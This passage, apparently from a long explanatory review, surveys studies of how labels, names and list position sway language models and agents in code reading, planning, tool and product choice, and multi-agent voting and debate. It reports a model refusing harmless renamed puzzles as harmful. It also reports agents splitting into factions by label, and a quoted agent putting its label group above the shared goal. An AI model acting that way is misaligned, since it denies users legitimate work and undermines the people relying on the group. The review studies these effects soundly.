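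All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be very different today, but two 2026 papers suggest that the problem remains. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured code and kept plausible but wrong names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* found that misleading names increased the errors that models made with high confidence, which a user can't spot by looking for signs of doubt.

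A model that performs equally well after names are changed isn't necessarily following the code. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 suggest descriptive names for code that a decompiler had recovered from finished programs. Decompilers use meaningless names such as `local_10`, and swapping these consistently made no detectable difference to the quality of the suggestions. Asjad then replaced each occurrence of a name separately, which breaks the program because one value may now have several names, but the suggestions were about as good as before. The model may have been guessing from the arithmetic and the loops, which hadn't changed. However, the test was small and could have missed an effect nearly as large as the suggestions' advantage over chance.

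### Blocks with strange names

Researchers were renaming puzzles to test language models before current reasoning models existed. A well-known example is Blocksworld, in which the model must plan a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the words for the moves and the blocks' arrangement with words that give no clue to their meaning. Any correct plan for one version becomes a correct plan for the other after translation.

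Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested the models of the time on both versions of 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems but only 0.8 percent of the renamed ones. No model without special training in reasoning solved even 5 percent of the renamed problems, and giving GPT-4 a key to the new words raised its score to only 10 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems because it classified them as harmful.

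OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. It solved 37.3 percent in another version that used random strings, although the researchers had also changed the prompt format. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), renaming lowered the model's score on delivery problems from 94 to 52 percent.

The best newer models lose much less accuracy when names are changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. The table shows how many problems each model solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that does not use the meanings of names.

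| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Reasoning training has not removed the effect, since GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer problems after the renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer, but it needed considerably more reasoning. In four kinds of problem, its reasoning often showed that it had recognised a familiar puzzle despite the strange names. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped there, but it can't explain the whole result, because the model solved only seven fewer problems in total across the four kinds it never recognised.

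Unfamiliar names may also make a plan harder to write down. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 of them with the original names and 16 with meaningless ones. The additional failures came from moves the rules didn't allow at that point and moves the model wrote in an invalid form. Poor planning could explain the illegal moves, but the invalid form may reflect trouble with the new vocabulary.

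### New names and new numbers in arithmetic

In a mathematics problem, a child's name doesn't affect how many apples the child has left after eating three. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic, a test with 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems, using different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

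This test doesn't isolate the effect of names, because new numbers require new calculations. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated it with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which could explain the change in four of them.

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) changed names and numbers separately. They wrote five versions of each of 248 problems, in nine languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English.

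| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 |

New names lowered these models' scores by less than two points, or about four questions, while new numbers lowered some models' scores by more than 13 points. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so the models might do better at their normal settings. Writing and running code is not an obvious remedy for the remaining losses. On 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found the smallest loss when the model reasoned in words, though the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

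### Is it a mistake to rely on names?

Names are usually good evidence of what a program does, because programmers choose them to explain the code. They also help when a program calls functions whose code the reader can't see, as programs often do. A model that ignored names would lose useful information, as CodeT5 did. People rely on names too, and misleading ones can give experienced programmers a false first impression. So if a model scores lower after names are removed, its reasoning isn't necessarily at fault.

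The mistake is trusting a name over code that contradicts it. The function `age_gap` returns 30 regardless of its name, so a model that answers 20 is wrong.

A defender of the models could reply that they also make mistakes when reading code. Suppose that names are wrong for 1 function in 100 and that a model misreads 5 in 100. Among 10,000 functions, the name would be right and the model's reading wrong in about 495 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 95. When the two disagree, trusting the name would then be correct about five times out of six.

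This is a reasonable policy for a model that reads ordinary code poorly. It is harder to defend for the models in Face/Off that matched 99 percent of programs to their descriptions without helpful names. It is also dangerous when someone chooses names to hide what a program does, because misleading names are then no longer rare. A model that reviews code for security needs to detect when a function called `check_password` accepts every password. If the name and the code don't match, the model can reread the code, run it, or report the mismatch to the user.

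## Do AI agents choose tools and products by name and list position?

An agent that calls an outside tool, such as a weather service, usually can't see the tool's code, so it can't check the name against the code as a model reading a function can. It has to rely on what the provider wrote about the tool. When several tools do the same job, the agent may have little basis for choosing among them except their names and positions in a list.

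### How an agent picks a tool

The process typically has four steps:

1. The agent works out what the user's request needs, such as tomorrow's forecast for Paris.
2. If there are too many tools to fit in a prompt, a search program makes a shortlist of those whose descriptions best match the request.
3. The system puts each shortlisted tool's name, description and parameters into the prompt. Parameters are the inputs a tool accepts, such as a city and a date.
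4. The model writes the name of one tool and fills in its parameters. The system then runs the tool and returns the result.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the model's choice in step 4. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for such tools. All the tools in a group did the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. They prepared 100 requests per group and checked by hand that none favoured a particular provider. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

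To measure bias, they used the total variation distance from an even split. If tool i gets a share pᵢ of the calls and there are K tools, it is

δ = ½ (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|).

If five tools get 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the calls, one tool is 40 points above an even share of 20 percent and the other four are each 10 points below. The differences add up to 0.80, and half of that, 0.40, is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even.

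Blankenstein and colleagues calculated this distance once for the tools and once for the five list positions, then averaged the two.

| Model | Tools | Positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
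| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

The combined scores are worse than they look. A model that always called the same tool would score 0.80 for tools and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that tool in every position equally often. A model that always called whichever tool was listed first would score 0 for tools and 0.80 for positions. Both would have a combined score of 0.40, only slightly above most of the scores in the table.

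In most groups, a model strongly preferred either one tool or one position. Position mattered most when no tool stood out, as it did for exam answers and summaries of similar quality. Most models also favoured the same tools. Among the tools that convert addresses to map coordinates, some got ten times as many calls as others.

### Which changes to the text matter?

The researchers then altered the tools' texts and measured how far each model's choices moved from the original split, again as a total variation distance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of the changes had these effects:

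| Change | Shift |
|---|---|
| Scramble all descriptions and parameter texts | 0.450 |
| Scramble only the most popular tool's description | 0.419 |
| Swap the descriptions of the most and least popular tools | 0.338 |

Scrambling the names as well produced the largest shift. Replacing only the names with random strings, or shuffling them among the tools, had smaller and less predictable effects. Scrambling only the parameter texts had the least effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded more to descriptions than to names.

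The groups behind these averages differed widely. Swapping two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity in one group and barely changed it in another. Scrambling the descriptions and parameter texts did not make the choices more even. Gemini's distance from an even split rose to more than 0.4, so it concentrated its calls more when it had less information.

Training data can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, and almost all of the increase came in the first third of the training. That was still below an even share of 20 percent, so familiarity was only one influence on the model's choice.

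### Current models and nearly identical tools

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested differences between tools that were smaller and easier to isolate. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, tools that differed in only one part of their listing.

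When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one listed in 92 to 100 percent of trials. The tools' names rarely affected the choice. Li and colleagues found that changing the parameters' names and structure had the largest effect. This seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, but in that study Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text describing the parameters instead.

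In one of their examples, two email tools differed only in the name of the field that held the recipient's address. One tool called the field `to`. The models chose the other tool only 1 to 10 percent of the time when it called the field `recipient_id`, but 35 to 51 percent of the time when it used `receiver`. The users' requests gave email addresses, and `recipient_id` suggests that the tool needs some other identifier. The penalty disappeared when both fields had the same written description, so the models were probably treating the name as a clue to what the tool needed.

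A real difference between tools could also outweigh position. When the user wanted to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini chose the first tool about 86 percent of the time when the listings were identical. Order didn't affect GPT-5.4 nano's choice when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language that the task required.

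The two studies found different position preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Li and colleagues' ordering task, it chose the first tool every time when the tools differed only in name or description. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21 percent of the time. The preferred position can evidently depend on the task or the prompt, so a correction estimated in one setting may worsen the bias in another.

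### Where a product appears on the page

Shopping agents make the same kind of choice, but they can also compare prices and ratings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and recorded which ones three models bought.

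All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. If all the products were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row.

The researchers also estimated how much a seller could raise a product's price without losing sales if the product moved to the top row. In their statistical model of Claude Sonnet 4's choices, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's appeal, and 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price is subtracted from it. The two effects cancel when the price rises by a factor of e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

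Telling the models to ignore position didn't solve the problem. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, so the cause wasn't just how they read images. Gemini's preference also moved from the bottom row to the top row between the preview version and the official release.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that position was worth much less to some models than Allouah and colleagues did. They offered pairs of closely matched headphones and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. First place was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price to the models that were sensitive to price, 14 percent to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent to two small models that largely ignored price. The studies probably differ partly because the headphones varied in little but price, while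 Allouah and colleagues' products varied in many ways, which made a higher price easier to overlook.

Reasoning may reduce the problem. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so their figures may overstate the effect in agents that reason before choosing.

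Order also matters less when the options involve a clear trade-off. In an example from *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a cheaper three-star hotel over a more expensive four-star one, whichever was listed first. Three smaller models chose the four-star hotel in both orders.

### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where both buyers and sellers use agents and offers arrive one at a time. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers.

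Position in the search results had little effect on the strongest models. When the results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but when hiring contractors it still accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

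Bansal and colleagues think the agents were accepting the first satisfactory offer instead of comparing several, which is different from favouring the first item in a complete list. Accepting the first offer would be sensible if waiting caused problems and the offers were equally good. But it would reward businesses for replying quickly instead of offering better prices, and customers would pay more if a cheaper offer arrived a moment later.

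This may help explain why customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in one restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. Longer lists may also have confused some models.

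### Is an even split the right goal?

To reduce this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues use a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to select every tool on the list that can do the job, and the system then picks one of these at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this lowered the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094.

The remedy requires an extra model call, and its filter sometimes excludes suitable tools. In a test with eight tools per request, more than 99 percent of the tools it kept were suitable, but it missed 11 percent of the suitable ones, and 23 percent when only two were suitable. If the filter keeps missing the same tool, that tool's provider still loses business.

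One argument for an even split is fairness. Many providers charge per call, so a tool called ten times as often earns about ten times as much, perhaps only because of how someone worded its description. When tools differ only in their labels, an even split also follows from equivariance, because swapping the labels changes nothing relevant and both tools must therefore have the same chance of being chosen.

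That argument doesn't apply to tools with different descriptions, such as those in *BiasBusters*. A preference for one of them might be justified if its description fits the request better. The position scores are clearer evidence of bias, because the researchers rotated the lists regardless of the tools' merits.

Tools that do the same job can also differ in ways the list doesn't show. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, compared three web search services that an agent could call in the same way but that differed in speed, cost, reliability and the quality of the resulting answers. Choosing the best service for each question with hindsight would have cost 37.5 percent less than always using the best single service, and would have improved the answer score by 11.8 percent.

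An even split can therefore be bad for the user. In another test by Chu and colleagues, three sources answered 64.3, 52.0 and 12.3 percent of questions correctly. Splitting the questions evenly among them would give correct answers only about 43 percent of the time. The researchers' own system, which learned from earlier results and took speed into account, answered 60.1 percent correctly.

Tool descriptions are a poor substitute for performance records, because the tools' providers write them. When Wang added several kinds of praise to the description of a tool whose stated limit was too small for the task, GPT-5.4 nano's rate of choosing it rose from 16 to 51 percent. It would be better to record how each tool performs, choose on that basis, and pick at random only when the records don't show which tool is better. New tools have no record, so the system would also have to try them on some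 calls to find out how good they are.

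## Do agents treat one another differently because of the labels they see?

Agents see names when they work with other agents, as they do when they pick a tool. A developer might have a Qwen model write code and a GPT model review it. The software that passes messages between them often labels each sender with a number, a model name or a role. Developers rarely intend these labels to guide decisions, but the labels can affect whom an agent votes for and whose answer it adopts.

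### Groups that form around a label

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two games. The agents came from up to five families of open models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In Leader Election, they had to agree on one representative. In Exclusion, they had to vote one another out until the group was no larger than the smallest family had been at the start. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

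A round of Leader Election has three steps:

1. Every agent votes for one agent, possibly itself.
2. It sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice.
3. In the next round, it reads only the messages addressed to it and votes again.

The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. Exclusion works similarly, but about two thirds of the agents must name the same target to remove it.

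The researchers ran every setting 50 times and varied what the agents saw about themselves and one another:

- No labels: the agents saw only numbered IDs such as `agent_0`.
- True labels: they also saw each agent's real family, as in `agent_0 (Qwen)`.
- Shuffled labels: every agent had the name of a family it didn't belong to.
- Colours: words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names. In some runs each family had its own colour, and in others the colours cut across families.

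To test whether groups formed along the labels, Del Giudice and colleagues turned each run into a network. The strength of the link from agent i to agent j is

w(i→j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j).

If `agent_3` writes to `agent_7` in four rounds and `agent_7` votes the same way in the next round three times, the link is 0.75. One test divided the average link between agents with the same label by the average between agents with different labels, then compared this ratio with those from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. If one agent never wrote to another, that link counted as zero, so the ratio reflects whom agents chose to contact as well as whom they agreed with.

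For the other test, an algorithm sorted the agents into clusters by how often their votes matched, without using the labels. The researchers then scored how well the clusters fitted the labels, where 0 is about chance level and 1 is a perfect fit. They counted a setting as divided only if it passed both tests. The table shows the fit for groups of nine with three agents from each family.

| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
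|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | real families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | real families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | real families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | colours shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | real families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The groups divided in all 24 settings with true or shuffled family names, in every setting with colours, and in none of the 12 without labels. When the family names were shuffled, the clusters followed the labels rather than the agents' real families. The models' reputations are not necessary for this division, since the groups also divided when the labels were colours, which have no reputation attached. In Exclusion, the colours divided these groups even more sharply than the family names did.

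The agents could not have corrected for false labels, because they mostly didn't know which family they belonged to. When the researchers asked them without giving a label, they named their family correctly in 35 percent of answers. After receiving a false label, they repeated it in 78 percent of answers and gave the true family in 11 percent.

The models might still have recognised others from their own family by writing style. To check, the researchers had each model compute the probability of the other agents' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own real family, whatever the labels, so there is a trace of shared style. For votes, however, they assigned higher probability to those from agents that shared their visible label, even if that label was false.

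The agents also discussed the labels openly. No message mentioned a model family when there were no labels, but about 60 percent of the messages in the 12-agent elections did when agents saw true labels. One Qwen model that had been told it was GPT wrote: "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

### What the division costs

On average across very different cases, true labels lowered the success rate in the two games from 96 to 81 percent. They also increased the number of rounds by about 30 percent and the number of tokens the agents generated by 55 percent.

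| Game | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Rounds, no labels | Rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

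The figures of 96 and 81 percent match the averages of the first five rows, excluding the last row, where the task was nearly impossible even without labels. Without the 12-agent Exclusion game, the average loss would be about 11 points instead of 15. Shuffled family names also lowered success in both games, though usually by less than true names did.

A divided group struggles to elect a leader because a candidate needs seven of the nine votes. Each of the three families has only three agents, so at least four of those votes must come from other families.

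In a third task, the group had to elect an agent whose answer to a hard science question would count for everyone. True labels lowered the share of correct group answers from 82 to 75 percent with 9 agents and from 72 to 64 percent with 12. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but backed another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It switched to the wrong answer after hearing it from two Qwen agents. The group elected the agent it had backed and got the question wrong. The agent that switched also gave a scientific reason, so the label may not have been the only cause.

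### Loyalty or a way to coordinate?

Del Giudice and colleagues compare their results to the psychologist Henri Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, published in 1970. Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial pretexts and had them share out money among boys they knew only by code number and group. The schoolboys tended to favour their own group, although they could not gain from it themselves. The colours in the agents' games similarly mark groups with no history and no conflicting interests.

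Similar behaviour can have different causes. The models were trained on a great deal of text about parties and coalitions, and may reproduce what usually happens when a group with visible factions holds an election. Voting by label could also be an attempt to cooperate. An agent that has to agree with eleven others on an arbitrary choice needs some way to narrow the options, and the label is the only visible difference apart from the numbers. Consistent with this, words such as "team" and "collaborative" became more common when the labels were false. We can't tell from the network whether an agent favours its own kind or is looking for an easy majority.

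All the models in these games were open and of moderate size, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The division didn't depend on a single model family. It persisted when the researchers removed Gemma, although the fit was only 0.10 to 0.23 in Leader Election with shuffled labels.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and letting only the orchestrator see them. If the orchestrator is a language model, the names may need to be hidden from it too. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that changing only the displayed model name affects which agent an orchestrator gives work to, and that hiding the name helps.

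### "Yours" and "theirs" in a debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often before a majority vote. The prompt normally identifies which of the earlier answers was the agent's own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether this information changes the outcome. They showed each of five copies of the same model its own previous answer and one other copy's. Because the copies are identical, the two answers are equally reliable on average, so a copy has no reason to give either one more weight.

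Choi, Zhu and Li describe an agent's beliefs by giving each possible answer k a strength α(k). The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. After reading the two earlier answers, it updates the strengths:

new α(k) = old α(k) + w_self (if k was its own answer) + w_peer (if k was the peer's answer).

Suppose an agent has answered B and its peer has answered C. The agent gives B a strength of 6, C a strength of 3, and all other answers together a strength of 1.

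| | B (its own) | C (the peer's) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) |
| Equal weights, 5 and 5 | 11 (55%) | 8 (40%) | 1 (5%) |
| Unequal weights, 2 for itself and 8 for the peer | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) | 1 (5%) |

The agent still favours B with equal weights, but it will probably switch to C with unequal weights, even though it initially thought B twice as likely and has since learned only who said what.

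Choi, Zhu and Li then look at the probability of adopting the peer's answer minus the probability of repeating one's own. If S is the total strength after the update, this gap is

gap = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / S,

where α_peer and α_self are the old strengths of the two answers. The first bracket reflects the agent's opinion of the answers, and the second reflects only whose they were. In the example, the gap is (3 − 6)/20 = −0.15 with equal weights and (3 − 6 + 6)/20 = 0.15 with unequal ones, so authorship accounts for 0.30.

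The researchers measured the effect of authorship in real models by removing every sign of who had written which answer. An agent that can't tell the answers apart by author has to weight them equally, so any change in the gap estimates the second bracket. The next table covers professional medicine questions on which the two agents had disagreed. If a row adds up to less than 100 percent, the agent sometimes gave a third answer.

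| Model | Took peer's answer, authors shown | Kept own, authors shown | Took peer's answer, authors hidden | Kept own, authors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Qwen-32B deferred to its peer four times out of five when it knew which answer was its own, and about half the time when it didn't. The gap between how often it deferred and how often it kept its own answer fell from 0.608 to 0.024. When Llama-8B didn't know which answer was its own, it kept its own more often than it deferred. The formula doesn't predict this for identical agents, so it is only an approximation.

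Across five models and four tests, authorship labels made agents more likely to favour the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which clearly favoured its own answers on school mathematics problems.

On the medical questions, deferring to other agents mostly didn't correct mistakes. When authorship was hidden, Qwen-32B gave up a right answer for a wrong one 64.3 percent less often, but gave up a wrong answer for a right one only 14.9 percent less often. Most other combinations of model and test showed the same tendency.

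These results don't conflict with the factions in the voting games, because an agent can trust other agents more than itself and still prefer those that share its label. Giving agents equal weight is the right standard only if they are equally reliable. In a debate between a strong model and a weak one, hiding the names also removes useful information about which model is more likely to be right.

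### Personas and role titles

Developers often tell an agent to act as a certain kind of person, called a persona, or give it a role title such as "judge". These labels are less arbitrary than a colour, because "expert" suggests knowledge, "industrialist" suggests interests, and a person's race or gender may affect their experience of the subject under discussion. An agent that changes its behaviour when given a persona may also be following its instructions. But the label can still be irrelevant to the task or false, as when a developer calls one of two copies of the same model the expert.

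Where a player comes from should be irrelevant in a card game. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told three models to act as people of various origins, religions, genders and professions, then tested them on five kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 percent with no persona to 45.0 percent when it acted as someone "from Africa", the study's largest drop in percentage points. With the same persona, its score on household tasks rose from 86 to 90 percent, and its scores for online shopping, database queries and operating a computer changed by about two points or less.

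All six racial and geographic personas lowered the card-game scores of both Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o-mini, but the losses don't follow a simple stereotype. Qwen3-235B did worst as a "White" person, falling from 61.7 to 37.9 percent, and GPT-4o-mini did worst as someone "from America". Cao and colleagues compared each persona with no persona, so part of the loss may come from adding any persona. A neutral persona, such as "a person", would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of the racial or geographic label.

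Stated gender and race can also affect how agents treat one another. In *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026), agents solved problems together and tried to persuade each other. They put less trust in the opinions of agents presented as men or as White, and agents with those personas also defended their own opinions less. As in the voting games, agents agreed more readily with others that had the same persona.

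Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, separated what an agent is told about itself from what its partner is told. They paired two copies of the same model, gave one an identity, and recorded how often each adopted the other's position after they disagreed. They tested eight open models on three sets of questions, in 8 million conversations overall.

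Having an identity made some agents more stubborn, even when their partner didn't know about it. In ten combinations of model and identity, this effect was significant on all three sets of questions, and it never went the other way. Most cases involved "Black" or "Older", in models from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families. Telling the partner about the identity had a much less consistent effect. Only GLM 4.7 Flash treated groups differently on all three sets. It was more receptive to Black partners than to White ones and, in one version of the test, more receptive to women than to men.

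The direction of the effect agrees with what Li, Liu and Feng found, but in these conversations an agent's identity changed its own behaviour more reliably than its partner's. An audit that measures only how agents respond to a labelled colleague could therefore miss much of the effect.

Role titles may work in a similar way. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. In one experiment, the researchers took conversations between two agents called "General Public", renamed the second agent "Judge", "Expert" or another title without changing the conversation, and then asked the agents for their verdicts.

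Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that a title such as Expert or Judge makes an agent hold its position more firmly, and that agents labelled General Public are flexible with everyone. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the second agent's early verdict matched the first agent's opening verdict 91 percent of the time when both were labelled General Public, 65 percent when the second was labelled Expert, and 54 percent when it was labelled Judge.

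Two details weaken this conclusion. GPT-4o often scored both texts equally when it had a title, and a tie lowers agreement without showing that the model held firm. DeepSeek R1, the only other model tested, showed a smaller drop in agreement on the same texts and no general drop on the other set.

### When a role competes with a payoff

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, and a table gives each agent's payoff for each of the 16 possible combinations of choices. The researchers checked whether the agents reached a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no agent could gain by changing its own choice alone.

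In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured the outcome in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody tries to stop it. Agents given descriptions of their characters' motives almost never reached this outcome, even when they also had the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, Qwen-7B reached it in 65 percent of runs and Qwen-32B in 90 percent, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it.

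The role names stayed in the prompt throughout, so the descriptions of motives caused the difference, and the names alone did not override the payoffs. Describing an activist as wanting to protect the environment gives the agent a goal that may conflict with the payoffs in the table, so following the description isn't clearly a mistake.

Qwen-32B's 90 percent is also weak evidence that the model was calculating payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs favoured the environmentally friendly outcome, it reached an equilibrium in only 16.6 percent of runs under the same conditions. A model that reasoned well about payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. The presence of a payoff table may simply have prompted it to act selfishly.

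### Bare numbers and speaking order

There is less evidence on plain IDs and speaking order. In the voting games, agents without family labels still saw IDs such as `agent_0` and `agent_1`, and they didn't split into groups. But each number belonged to a single agent, so it couldn't mark a group as a shared colour could. The tests also measured only clustering. If every agent had preferred `agent_0` because of its number, the group would have elected a leader quickly and the tests would have found no division. Such a preference might even be useful, since agents sometimes need an arbitrary label to reach agreement or divide work.

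We can learn little about speaking order from most of these experiments because the agents answered simultaneously or without seeing one another's choices. In the study of role titles, the General Public agent always spoke first, so we can't tell what would have happened if the Judge had. The closest evidence comes from the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, where agents preferred the first offer. But an agent that accepts an early offer can stop looking, while an agent in a debate has to read the other answers anyway. A direct test would keep the agents and their messages the same and change only the agents' numbers or the order of the messages.

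## When do agents need an arbitrary label to divide the work?

A group of agents that ignores every arbitrary label can also fail, because sometimes only a label lets them take on different jobs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mention a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. This caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars running the same software in the same situation can keep waiting for each other.

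Computer scientists call the missing step symmetry breaking, which means getting identical agents in identical situations to act differently from one another.

### Why identical agents can't split two tasks

Suppose two copies of a model each have to take one of two tasks, A and B, without talking to each other. They have the same prompt, and each always gives its most probable answer. If one copy chooses A, so does the other. If they find out that they chose the same task and try again, they still have the same information, so they either both stay with A or both switch to B. A more capable model wouldn't help, because both copies would still reason the same way and make the same choice.

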